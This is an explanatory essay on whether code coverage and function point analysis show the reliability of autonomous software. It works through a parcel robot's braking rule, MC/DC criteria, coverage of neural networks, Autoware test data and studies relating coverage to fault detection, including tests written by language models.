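# Can coverage analysis and function point analysis establish the reliability of autonomous software?

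## Reliability, software metrics and autonomous software

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time, or a stated number of uses, in a stated environment. Coverage analysis measures how much of a program its tests have exercised, and function point analysis measures how much functionality the program delivers to its users. Both give numbers before anyone relies on the software. Whether those numbers are evidence that the software will work is an old question for ordinary programs and a harder one for autonomous software, which chooses actions from what it senses or reads, without a person approving each one. Examples are the driving software of a robot taxi and an AI agent that books travel and edits files.

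### A robot that brakes for people

A robot that carries parcels along pavements, for example, has to brake for anyone in its way. A camera feeds a neural network, which is a function with many numerical parameters that its developers have fitted to labelled pictures. The network outputs p, the probability that a person is ahead. A rangefinder measures d, the distance in metres to the nearest thing in front. The robot also stores a map of its streets, which it uses to plan its route and updates as it drives. A programmer has written one rule by hand: brake if p is above 0.5 and d is under 4.

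On a rainy night, a woman in a dark coat steps out three metres ahead of a robot. The rangefinder reads 3, but the network outputs 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot drives on. The robot has failed even though every line of its program ran as written.

The p in this story describes one picture, whereas reliability is a probability about the robot over many occasions of use. The definition given above is the usual one. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of software reliability engineering, takes it from a 1991 American standard and adds that program runs can replace hours as the unit. For the robot, the natural unit is the encounter, an occasion when a person is ahead and within four metres.

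### Failures, faults and oracles

In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) count as a failure any run whose outputs depart from the requirements, including answers that arrive too late. A robot that brakes correctly but half a second after the deadline has therefore failed, and so has one that halts for a bin bag if the requirements forbid needless stops. Engineers usually sort failures by severity, and the arithmetic below covers only failures to detect a person.

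A fault is a defect in the software that can cause a failure, but the number of faults is a poor guide to how often failures happen. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines a fault's "size" as the probability that it makes the software fail on a test case drawn at random from real use. Sizes vary enormously. The guide cites field data from 1984 in which E. N. Adams found that some 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could remove a hundred such faults without any user noticing.

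Even counting faults is unreliable, because one tester may need several fixes for a problem that another solves with a single, better-informed fix. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that one cannot properly say a program contains a given number of faults, only that it is faulty.

Even locating the robot's fault is hard. It might lie in the network's parameters, in a training set with too few pictures of wet streets at night, or in the choice of 0.5 as the threshold. It helps to follow Strigini and Littlewood, who identify a fault with the set of inputs on which the software fails and which a successful fix would make it handle correctly. On that view, developers who retrain the network on more night pictures have removed a fault if the robot now brakes for the woman in the dark coat. But retraining also changes the network's output on many other inputs, and the robot may now fail on some that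 it used to handle safely. Reliability improves by the total size of the faults removed, less the size of any that the change has added.

Testing also requires a test oracle, a person or program that decides whether each result was right. For a function that computes arcsines, a table of correct values will do. For the robot, the oracle must establish whether there was a person ahead, which is also the network's task. Test engineers know the answer in a simulation because they placed the pedestrian, but on a real street a reviewer has to watch the recordings. Strigini and Littlewood note that practical oracles pass some runs in which the software failed and flag some in which it worked. An oracle that catches nine failures in ten and raises no false alarms yields a failure probability a tenth too low, which is tolerable. It is worse if the reviewer works from the same dark, rain-streaked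 picture as the network and overlooks the same people, because the test then misses the failures it most needed to find.

### The operational profile

Software failure can be described in terms of probability even though a program given the same input in the same state produces the same output, at least in principle. Strigini and Littlewood attribute the uncertainty to not knowing exactly which inputs make the program fail or which inputs it will receive next. "Input" must include everything that affects the program's behaviour, including what it has stored from earlier runs. The robot's map is an input in this sense. If the map shows a passage behind the school as open on Monday and closed on Friday, the same delivery order takes the robot past different people.

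An operational profile lists the situations in which software is used, with the probability of each. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories explained how to build one in a 1993 article, *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. The developer works in stages, from the system's customers to each customer's types of user, then to the modes in which the system runs, the functions people use in each mode, and the operations that carry out those functions. Each stage has its own probabilities. A later account, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when it is complete. Musa (1999), a set of slides, gives the example of a telephone product that forwards calls. The most common operation, a voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager, has a probability of 0.18. The same call unanswered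 has a probability of 0.17, and a fax call 0.15. The probabilities of all the operations add up to 1.

According to a National Academies Press text on statistics and software testing, a description of how software is used must include infrequent and exceptional uses as well as common and typical ones.

Suppose that every encounter happens either by day or on a rainy night. By day the robot fails once in 100,000 encounters, a probability of 0.00001. On rainy nights it fails once in 1,000, a probability of 0.001. To get the failure probability for the whole of its use, weight each figure by the share of encounters to which it applies and add. In a dry town, where 1% of encounters fall on rainy nights:

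0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199, or about 0.00002

The operator then sends the same robot to a wet town with long winter evenings, where the share is 30%:

0.70 × 0.00001 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.000307, or about 0.0003

| Share of encounters on rainy nights | Failure probability per encounter | About one failure in | Chance of 10,000 encounters without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00002 | 50,000 | 82% |
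| 30% | 0.0003 | 3,300 | 5% |

The robot is roughly 15 times more likely to fail in the wet town, and nobody has touched its code, its parameters or its threshold. Even in the dry town, half of all failures come from the one encounter in a hundred that falls on a rainy night. Each further percentage point of rainy nights adds about 0.00001, as much as the robot's entire daytime failure probability. (The last column treats encounters as independent. In practice the same rain falls on a whole evening's encounters, so failures would bunch together and the percentages are only rough.)

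Reliability is therefore a property of the software and its use together, so any measurement of the code alone gives the same result in both towns.

The robot's figures are invented, but the effect is well documented. Strigini and Littlewood write that operating systems have dramatically different profiles from one user to the next, and so very different reliabilities as their users perceive them. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter on American defence systems, calls it highly likely that one system will have different reliability values under different profiles of use. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes an industrial case, a large system whose reliability in beta test, the trial with outside users before general release, differed from what the developers' model predicted, although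 they had used an operational profile to drive their own testing. The paper's explanation is that the two profiles differed. Software does not wear out, but Lyu writes that its reliability can drop when people abruptly change how they use it.

A complete claim of reliability therefore names its environment. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the claim is that, at a stated level of confidence, the software has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in an environment described by probabilities. If the claim omitted the environment, the 0.995 figure could be right in one town and badly wrong in another.

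### What the two metrics were for

Coverage analysis was developed to judge how thoroughly a program has been tested, rather than how reliable it is. Testers need such a measure because any program of interest has far more possible inputs than they could ever try. Coverage analysis measures the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have executed, and identifies the parts they have never run. Strigini and Littlewood define test coverage in their glossary but mark the entry "Not relevant for this document". Their guide to measuring reliability discusses coverage criteria only under the heading of combining statistical testing with other checks.

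Function point analysis was developed to estimate a program's size, and from that the cost and effort of building it. Better estimates were needed, because those for cost and schedule often missed the final figure by a factor of two or more, according to the National Research Council's *Critique of Some Current Applications of Statistics in Software Engineering* (1996). Analysts count the inputs, outputs, inquiries and data files that the program offers its users. They can do this from a description of the program, before any code exists.

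### Context and learned parameters

NASA defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and contrasts autonomy with automation, in which a machine follows a sequence of actions its engineers fixed in advance. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) divides autonomous behaviour into five functions: perceiving the surroundings, keeping an up-to-date model of them, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting over time. The robot perceives its surroundings through its camera network and rangefinder, and its map is the model. It has a simple conflict between two goals, prompt delivery and caution, and it plans a route. It adapts very little, because its parameters stay fixed after training, although its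 map still changes.

Two properties of autonomous software affect any attempt to measure its reliability. The first is that its behaviour depends on context. The telephone product's profile consisted of callers' requests, which a company could estimate from the records of similar products. The robot's profile includes weather, clothing, roadworks and dogs. Schumann and He (2020), in *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a NASA contractor report, observe that nobody can specify an unknown environment in the requirements, because then it would be known. The profile also changes, partly in response to the robot. Harel and colleagues suggest that people may take more liberties with autonomous machines than with other road users. Pedestrians who have learned that the robot always stops may step out closer in front of it, so that it faces harder encounters than those on which its developers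 measured it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, call assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all" for much the same reason.

The other property is that much of the behaviour sits in learned parameters. The code that runs a trained network is short. It multiplies the inputs by the parameters, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Schumann and He point out that it needs no dynamic memory and has a fixed worst-case running time, both of which safety engineers like. All of what they call the "knowledge" is in the parameters. With an older parameter file, from before the developers had any night pictures, the robot may miss many more people in the rain even though its code is identical.

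Learned components also make it less clear when a requirement has been violated. Schumann and He give the example of a system that should recognise a stop sign in 99.99% of cases. A single missed sign does not violate this requirement; only a recognition rate below 99.99% does, and that rate again depends on the operational profile.

Machine learning accounts for only part of the difficulty. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the problems would remain even if every open question about learned components were answered, or if engineers went back to conventional programming throughout. A vehicle with a hand-written braking rule would still encounter streets that the rule's author had not imagined.

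### Two questions for any measure

Anyone who offers a software measure as evidence of reliability should be able to say whether it changes when reliability changes and whether one can derive a failure probability from it.

One can test the first quickly by moving the robot from the dry town to the wet one, or swapping its parameter file, and seeing whether the measure changes. A measure that changes may still not give a probability. For example, the number of open bug reports might fall steadily as a program improves without showing whether the program fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million. Separate failure rates for day and for rainy nights are more useful, because an operator who knows the weather in a third town can combine them into a rate for that town, provided the people and streets there are otherwise similar.

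These questions set a high standard, and a measure can be useful without meeting it. The National Research Council, in its 2015 chapter, reports that models built on code changes, complexity, test coverage and similar data have often predicted code quality well, and it recommends them to the US Department of Defense. But it distinguishes the probability that faults are present, which developers can measure before deployment, from the probability that a given part of the software will fail in operation, which they cannot measure directly until the software is in use. Much of the appeal of coverage and function points is that both are available before deployment. For the same reason, estimating a failure probability from either one requires further evidence about how the software will be used.

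## How code coverage is measured and what it leaves out

Engineers measure code coverage with a tool that instruments the program by inserting a counter at every point of interest, such as the start of each branch. They run the tests, check which counters have increased, and divide the number of items executed by the total. According to the vendor Validas' page *Code Coverage Tools QKit*, recent versions of the free tools gcov and clang support even MC/DC, a demanding criterion defined below.

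Suppose the hand-written part of the robot's program has 2,000 statements and the tests execute 1,700 of them. Statement coverage is 1,700 / 2,000, or 85%, and someone has to explain why the other 300 did not run. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible reasons. A test may be missing, as when 120 statements plan a new route around a closed passage but no test includes one. A requirement may be missing, as when 40 statements stop the robot if its battery overheats but no written requirement covers this. Another 60 statements may be dead code, left over from a sonar sensor the robot no longer carries. The last 80 are deactivated code, which runs only on a larger model of the robot.

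The team writes the missing requirement and tests and deletes the dead code. Coverage rises to 1,860 of 1,940 statements, or 96%. The other 80 need a written justification, and NASA suggests ensuring that such code cannot run by accident.

Sorting the gaps this way is often more useful than the percentage. *Structural Testing*, a textbook chapter, treats coverage mainly as a guide to which tests to write next. Raising the percentage for its own sake is easy, because software can generate tests for whatever code remains unexecuted. A test written only to execute a line raises coverage even if no one has decided what that line should do. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) describes a test generator for the car industry and cautions that the extra tests must still address the system's safety requirements.

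### From statements to paths

A decision is a true-or-false expression on which the program acts, and its conditions are the simple comparisons inside it. The robot's braking rule is one decision with two conditions:

```
brake = false
if p > 0.5 and d < 4:
    brake = true
```

The usual criteria ask for progressively more, with one exception.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Smallest set for the braking rule |
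|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | One test, with both conditions true |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | Two tests: both conditions true, then either one false |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition both true and false | Two tests: only the first true, then only the second |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | Three tests |
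| Path coverage | Follow every route through the program | Two tests for a single pass through the rule |

Condition coverage is the exception. It sounds stricter than branch coverage, but its two tests can be a person far away and a bin close by. Each condition has then been both true and false, and the robot has never braked. (This assumes that the program evaluates both conditions every time. Many languages skip the second once the first is false.)

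MC/DC, short for modified condition/decision coverage, closes this loophole. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, state it in two parts: every condition has taken both values, and the tests have shown that every condition independently affects the decision's outcome. The criterion comes from DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. *MC/DC coverage measurement of C programs* gives the standard's wording, which also requires the tests to use every point of entry and exit. For the braking rule, three tests are enough:

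| Test | p | d | p > 0.5 | d < 4 | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | true | true | yes |
| B | 0.9 | 8 | true | false | no |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | false | true | no |

Tests A and C differ only in p, and the robot brakes in only one of them, so the first condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests A and B show the same for the distance. Both conditions pass, so MC/DC coverage is 2 / 2, or 100%. MC/DC doesn't require a test in which both conditions are false. That saves only one test here, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, and as few as 11 tests can satisfy MC/DC.

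Path coverage is easy to achieve for one pass through the rule but infeasible for the robot as a whole. If the robot applies the rule ten times a second, and each pass can end in braking or not, there are 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, possible paths in one second and 2 to the power 600 in a minute. Some of these paths are physically impossible, but even a tiny fraction of them is more than anyone can test. NASA nevertheless gives the number of paths tested out of those possible as an example of a coverage figure for safety-critical components. This measure makes sense only for small pieces of code without long loops.

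### What the three tests miss

The three tests reach 100% even if nobody checks their results. A test that calls the braking rule without checking the answer increments the same counters as one that compares the answer with the requirement. Tests that check little are common in robotics. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, found code-based tests in only 18% of the repositories examined. Most of these tests checked basic matters, such as whether the program had set all its parameters at the start, and none checked whether the controller's outputs were correct over time.

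A test can also miss a fault because its oracle monitors the wrong variables. In *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013) report that tests satisfying MC/DC frequently ran faulty code without the effects reaching the variables that the oracle monitored. For example, the robot might compute the wrong brake signal while standing still, and an oracle that checks only its speed would pass the run.

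The tests can also miss incorrect thresholds. Tests A, B and C give the same three results for any probability threshold from 0.2 up to just under 0.9, and for any distance threshold above 2 metres and up to 8 metres. If the robot needs 6 metres to stop on wet paving, the rule's 4-metre threshold is a fault that these tests cannot detect. Further tests at 3.9 and 4.1 metres would confirm that the programmer typed 4 as intended, but would not reveal that 4 was the wrong choice. None of these tests would detect that the rangefinder had been replaced by one that reports feet, which would give a reading of about 10 for the woman 3 metres away.

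Coverage analysis cannot detect missing code. Suppose the rangefinder freezes and keeps reporting eight metres. If the program has no line that checks the age of a reading, coverage can still be 100%, because it counts only the lines that exist. The omission can be found only by comparing the program with a list of what it should do. In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison for the perception software of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its design fulfilled 38 of 58 safety requirements, and did not fulfil most of those specific to machine learning.

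Code coverage also doesn't measure timing. The braking rule may return the right answer half a second late because the network was still processing the previous picture, but the coverage counts would be the same as if it had been on time. Engineers have to test execution time and memory use separately. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues examined one complex module of a driving framework and found that current practice for such tests is difficult to apply to software this complex.

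Code coverage also leaves out the robot's surroundings. Test C sets p to 0.2 and counts driving on as correct, on the assumption that 0.2 means nobody is there. The rule behaved exactly as it does in test C when the woman in the dark coat stepped out. Coverage also stays the same when the robot moves from the dry town to the wet one. NASA's handbook notes that executing code does not amount to testing it in every situation. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, cites work on simulated driving in which code coverage correlated only weakly with critical faults in behaviour.

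### The same rule written two ways

The MC/DC figure also depends on the programmer's style. Rajan and colleagues illustrate this with a three-input expression that fits the robot well. Suppose the developers fit a second camera, and the requirements now say that the robot should brake only if both cameras detect a person and the rangefinder finds something near. The programmer types "or" where "and" belongs:

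```
seen = left or right
brake = seen and near
```

The team runs four tests.

| Test | Left camera | Right camera | Near | Brake, as written | Brake, as required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | no | no |
| 2 | false | true | false | no | no |
| 3 | false | false | true | no | no |
| 4 | true | true | true | yes | yes |

These tests satisfy MC/DC on both lines. On the first line, tests 1 and 3 show that the left camera can change the value of "seen", and tests 2 and 3 show that the right camera can too. On the second line, tests 1, 3 and 4 supply the same three combinations as the original braking rule. The code still contains the fault, even though coverage is 100% and all four results agree with the requirements.

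Now write the identical logic on one line:

```
brake = (left or right) and near
```

With the same four tests, MC/DC falls to 33% by Rajan and colleagues' count, though there is no standard way of scoring partial MC/DC. It falls because of masking. In tests 1 and 2 nothing is near, so the answer is "no" whatever the cameras report, and neither test shows that a camera can affect braking. To reach 100% on the single line, the team has to add a test in which exactly one camera detects a person and something is near. The robot brakes in that test, which violates the requirements and reveals the fault.

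To find out how much this matters in practice, the same researchers produced two versions of each of six civil aviation systems for flight guidance and cockpit displays. The versions behaved identically, but one split its logic into many simple steps and the other folded the steps into longer expressions. The researchers generated tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on the split version, then ran them on the folded one. The tests achieved between 13.6% and 88.3% of the MC/DC possible there, an average shortfall of 29.5 percentage points. The worst case was a display manager consisting almost entirely of complicated true-or-false logic, whose split version needed 23 tests while its folded version needed 463.

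Coverage dropped in all six systems, though that is a small sample. It hardly changed in two toy examples, which had only simple decisions from the start. The researchers therefore warn against using toy examples in experiments.

Folding the logic also helped reveal conditions that had no influence on the output. In one flight guidance system, many such conditions had looked testable in the split version, and folding lowered the highest MC/DC that any set of tests could achieve from 91.2% to 41.9%.

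A team that has to show 100% MC/DC can therefore make the task easier by breaking up its expressions, without improving its tests. Programmers often do this just because short steps are easier to read. In a related study of how well such tests find faults, *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure*, Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues (2008) conclude that engineers would do better to measure MC/DC on the folded version. Their remedy changes only the copy of the program on which the tool computes coverage. It would make figures from different teams easier to compare, but it would not close any of the gaps described in the previous section.

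### Network code is covered at once or never

The criteria so far apply to the hand-written rule. The network that supplies p runs on code of a very different kind, which in outline looks like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit:
        total = sum of (input × parameter)
        if total > 0: output = total
        otherwise:    output = 0
```

The last two lines are a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function commonly applied to each unit's total. Besides its loops, the program contains one decision with one condition. Almost any picture will switch some units on and leave others off, so a single photograph of an empty wall executes every statement, takes both branches and satisfies MC/DC. Some networks instead use tanh, a smooth function that needs no branch.

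Running this code on one photograph brings its coverage to 100%, so testing it on more photographs cannot raise the figure. Coverage is the same for the network trained on night pictures and the older one that misses people in the rain, and it would be the same for a network with random parameters. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) explain in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* that developers cannot write a network's expected behaviour into its control flow, the branches and loops that coverage criteria count. The behaviour is in the parameters, and even LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has more than 60,000 of them.

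Retraining can affect coverage elsewhere in the program. If a test starts from a picture and the new network outputs 0.4 where the old one gave 0.8, the first condition of the braking rule flips, and the rule's MC/DC coverage may drop. An attentive team would notice the drop, but a team that feeds p directly into the rule, as in tests A to C, would see no change.

One could instead treat each unit as a branch that is on for some pictures and off for others. Testing until every unit has been on at least once and off at least once is feasible, though sometimes laborious. The equivalent of path coverage would require testing every pattern of on and off across the whole network. A network with n units has up to 2 to the power n patterns, which is 8 for three units and about 2 followed by 90 zeros for 300 units. Real networks often have many thousands of units.

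Some on/off patterns of a network's units can never occur. For example, three ReLU units in one layer with two inputs have eight conceivable patterns. Each unit switches from off to on along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns is impossible. Working out which patterns are possible in a large network is very difficult, and the tester would not know how many there are or how to execute them all.

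Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, state that full MC/DC coverage of a neural network is trivial with tanh activations and intractable with ReLU. Their more basic objection is that nobody can dictate what an individual unit in a network stands for, and researchers can only try to work it out afterwards. In ordinary code, by contrast, a condition such as "d < 4" usually stands for a situation that somebody had in mind, such as "something is near", so covering both of its outcomes tests two situations that matter.

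Even a pattern that the tests have covered is weak evidence. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, a ReLU network's score (the number it turns into a probability in its last step) is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and that sum can still cross the threshold. A woman might produce the same pattern in a pale coat, with p at 0.6, as in a dark coat, with p at 0.3. A test with the pale coat would cover the pattern and pass without revealing the failure with the dark coat. Researchers have since designed coverage measures for networks, of which neuron coverage is the best known, and these need to be judged separately.

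### Coverage measured on driving software

Real driving systems combine learned models with ordinary program logic. *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (2020) counts 28 learned models in version 5.0 of Apollo, all interwoven with ordinary code. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani and colleagues (2019) checked Apollo against the software guidelines of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They used both numerical and qualitative measures to assess it against the standard's recommendations on design, implementation and testing. They were concerned partly because much driving software was written for the mass market and not intended for cars.

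*From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) reports that the study found significant gaps, particularly in modules that depend on deep-learning libraries running on graphics processors. The method for measuring coverage on such processors is also recent. In 2022, Martín Alemán, Agenjo and colleagues explained in *On the MC/DC code coverage of Vulkan SC GPU code* how to apply MC/DC to programs written for Vulkan SC, an interface for safety-critical graphics code. They said nobody had done so before.

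In *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report newer figures for Autoware, a driving system with more than 200,000 lines of code, mostly C++. They ran all the unit tests that its developers had written. A unit test calls one function in isolation, as tests A to C call the braking rule. Autoware has ten modules, each divided into packages, and eight of the modules have tests that run.

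| Part of Autoware | Packages with tests | Functions executed in those packages |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 of 21 | 210 of 1,313 (16%) |
| Localisation | 3 of 9 | 23 of 56 (41%) |
| Control | 5 of 13 | 149 of 204 (73%) |
| All eight modules with tests | 40 of 103 | 803 of 2,206 (36%) |

Planning, which decides where the vehicle goes and how fast, has by far the most functions of these three modules and the lowest share executed. The two modules without runnable tests are perception and sensing. Wang and colleagues explain that the performance of these two depends more on learned models and sensors than on the logic of the code. That is true of the networks, for which a coverage figure would mean little. But a perception module usually also contains ordinary code that resizes pictures, converts coordinates and matches the times of different sensors' readings, and a fault there could make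 the vehicle miss a pedestrian just as a poorly trained network could.

Line coverage is 17.7% overall, but 89.4% if one counts only functions that contain branches and that the tests enter. The developers tested thoroughly where they tested at all, and the second figure alone does not show how much code they left untested. Branch coverage would have helped, but the researchers left it out when they later evaluated machine-written tests, because the branches their tool counted did not match those in the source code.

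The unit tests missed an entire file that estimates the vehicle's position. They also missed a function that computes speed along a planned route, the lines that respond when a message from the motion sensor arrives too late, and code that handles errors while a component is loading. The robot with the frozen rangefinder had no code for the kind of event that a late message represents. Autoware's programmers did write that code, so coverage analysis can show that the unit tests never ran it.

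These figures cover unit tests only. Running the whole system in a simulator, the more usual way to test driving software, would execute much more of the code, so the share of Autoware that has ever run under test may be higher than 17.7%. But a sensor message would arrive late in a simulator run only if somebody arranged for it.

Wang and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, to write tests for 390 functions that the human tests had already covered. With a basic prompt, the generated tests reached line coverage of 13.9% and 11.4%. When the researchers supplied information about dependencies between the packages, coverage rose to 18.4% and 23.0%. Most of the test files failed to compile. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would very probably produce more tests that run. Among the tests that did compile, the most common error was a failed check, often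 because the model had predicted the wrong return value. A better model could avoid this error by running each function and recording its output as the expected answer, but then coverage would rise and every test would pass even if some of the functions were wrong.

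## Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

A test suite, meaning all the tests for a program, can reach 100% coverage and still miss a fault in a rule with two conditions. Suites with higher coverage might still usually find more faults, and programs with such suites might fail less often in use. Researchers have studied the first claim many times. There is less evidence on the second because studying it requires records of the failures users had after release.

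### Planted faults

Nobody has a full list of the faults in a real program, so in most experiments researchers plant some. A mutation tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result than it gave on the original program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

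Tests A, B and C satisfy MC/DC on the robot's braking rule. Here is how they do on five mutants of it.

| Change to the rule | What happens in tests A, B and C | Killed? |
|---|---|---|
| "and" becomes "or" | The robot now brakes in B and C | yes |
| p > 0.5 becomes p < 0.5 | It no longer brakes in A, and brakes in C | yes |
| d < 4 becomes d > 4 | It no longer brakes in A, and brakes in B | yes |
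| d < 4 becomes d ≤ 4 | No change | no |
| p > 0.5 becomes p ≥ 0.5 | No change | no |

The mutation score is 3 / 5, or 60%, although MC/DC coverage is 100%. Two more tests, one at exactly 4 metres and one with p at exactly 0.5, would raise the mutation score to 100%. A mutation score is harder to inflate than coverage, because a test that never checks its result kills almost no mutants. But mutants are made by changing the program as written, so a suite can score 100% even if the rule's 4-metre threshold is wrong.

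Planted faults, or mutants, may not resemble real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, found that test suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, even after allowing for coverage. The mutation score is therefore a reasonable way to compare suites, at least on code that people wrote.

### Whether to hold the number of tests fixed

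Inozemtseva and Holmes reported the best-known experiment in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built 31,000 test suites of fixed sizes by drawing at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs. For each suite, they measured statement coverage, branch coverage, modified condition coverage (a relative of MC/DC) and the mutation score.

Across suites of all sizes, coverage and mutation score had a moderate to high correlation. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation typically fell to between low and moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post on the experiment, concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

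Suppose, for example, that suites of 10 tests cover 40% to 50% of a program and kill about 30% of the mutants, while suites of 100 tests cover 80% to 90% and kill about 70%. Across all the suites, mutation score rises with coverage. But among the suites of 10 tests, those with 50% coverage may kill no more mutants than those with 40%.

There is a case against holding test suite size fixed when measuring the effect of coverage. A team that wants to raise coverage from 60% to 80% does so by writing tests. Those extra tests are part of how coverage has its effect, so fixing their number removes some of that effect from the measurement. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) reject treating size as a nuisance variable to be held constant. They compare coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing with a method that accounts for size without fixing it. They also propose "probabilistic coupling",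 a way to approximate the chance that a suite which meets a set of test goals will detect a given fault. For example, if one in four of the tests that execute the braking branch would also reveal a wrong threshold, a suite with one of those tests, picked at random, has a 25% chance of revealing it.

Both analyses seem legitimate, but for different decisions. If a manager can run exactly 100 tests and is deciding whether to choose them for coverage, the fixed-size result suggests that doing so helps only modestly. A manager comparing two finished suites, one with 60% coverage and a larger one with 80%, has no reason to ignore the difference in size.

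Studies closer to that second situation have reported results more favorable to coverage. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) points out that practitioners usually judge a single test suite rather than compare several. It found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than block, branch or path coverage did, using both hand-written and generated suites from a large set of open-source projects. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) reviews older experiments with real faults, which also found a positive relation between coverage and fault detection, though on small programs.

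The case against coverage is strongest where a tool writes tests specifically to raise it. Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, compared such tests with random ones, mostly on avionics systems. Random suites of equal size often found as many faults or more. They also generated random tests and kept a subset that preserved their coverage, and these suites found up to 13.5% more faults than suites generated to achieve coverage. This fits the masking problem in the two-camera rule. A generator that aims only to raise coverage can stop as soon as a test raises it, even if the effect of a fault would not reach the brakes in that test.

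### Tests written by language models

Researchers who evaluate tests written by language models mostly report coverage, and sometimes mutation scores. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked whether either measure indicates how well the tests detect real bugs. They used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes a faulty and a repaired version of each program. They selected 318 methods (Java's name for functions) and had 11 language models write tests for both versions of each. Two of the models ran both with and without explicit reasoning, making 13 settings in total. This produced 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests, or about 12 tests per suite.

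They counted a bug as detected if at least one test in the suite passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. They then drew 100 methods at random, with their suites, and computed the average coverage and the share of bugs detected. They did this 1,000 times with all the models pooled and 1,000 times for each model alone. Finally, they averaged the results for each of the 13 settings and correlated those averages. To control for suite size, they cut every suite to 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen tests.

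The table gives the correlation with real-bug detection when the models had seen the repaired code. Zhao and colleagues call values below 0.4 weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

| Measure | All models pooled | Across the 13 settings | Across settings, 10 tests per suite | Across settings, 3 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
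| Modified condition coverage | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Mutation score | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Within a single model, the correlations between coverage and bug detection were typically below 0.2, so a method whose tests covered more code was hardly more likely to have its bug caught. Across models, coverage and bug detection are high together, probably because a better model writes tests that both reach more code and check it more sensibly. Branch coverage may therefore help someone choose between models, but prompting the chosen model for more coverage may not find many more bugs.

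Thirteen data points is also a very small sample. The approximate 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.87 for the statement coverage correlation of 0.62, and about 0.59 to 0.96 for the branch coverage correlation of 0.86. These intervals are probably too narrow, because two pairs of settings share a model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the tests are in Java.

The experiment is also relevant to the dispute about size, because the number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score. The correlation was about 0.03 in the pooled data and at most 0.1 for a variant of the score that counts only the mutants the tests reach. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2014 result to how the suites were built. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests from a pool for the whole project, so a larger suite exercised more of the program. A language model writes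 a suite for one method, and tends to write more tests when the method has more behaviour to check.

All of these figures assume that the model reads correct code, but people often want tests because they suspect the code is wrong. When the researchers gave the models the faulty versions, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, whether they pooled the results, looked within each model or compared models. This is because a model can write tests that expect the faulty behavior. For example, one function should report that two pieces of text are equal if their characters match, but the faulty version reports "not equal" when the program stores them as different types. A model that read the faulty version wrote a test expecting "not equal".

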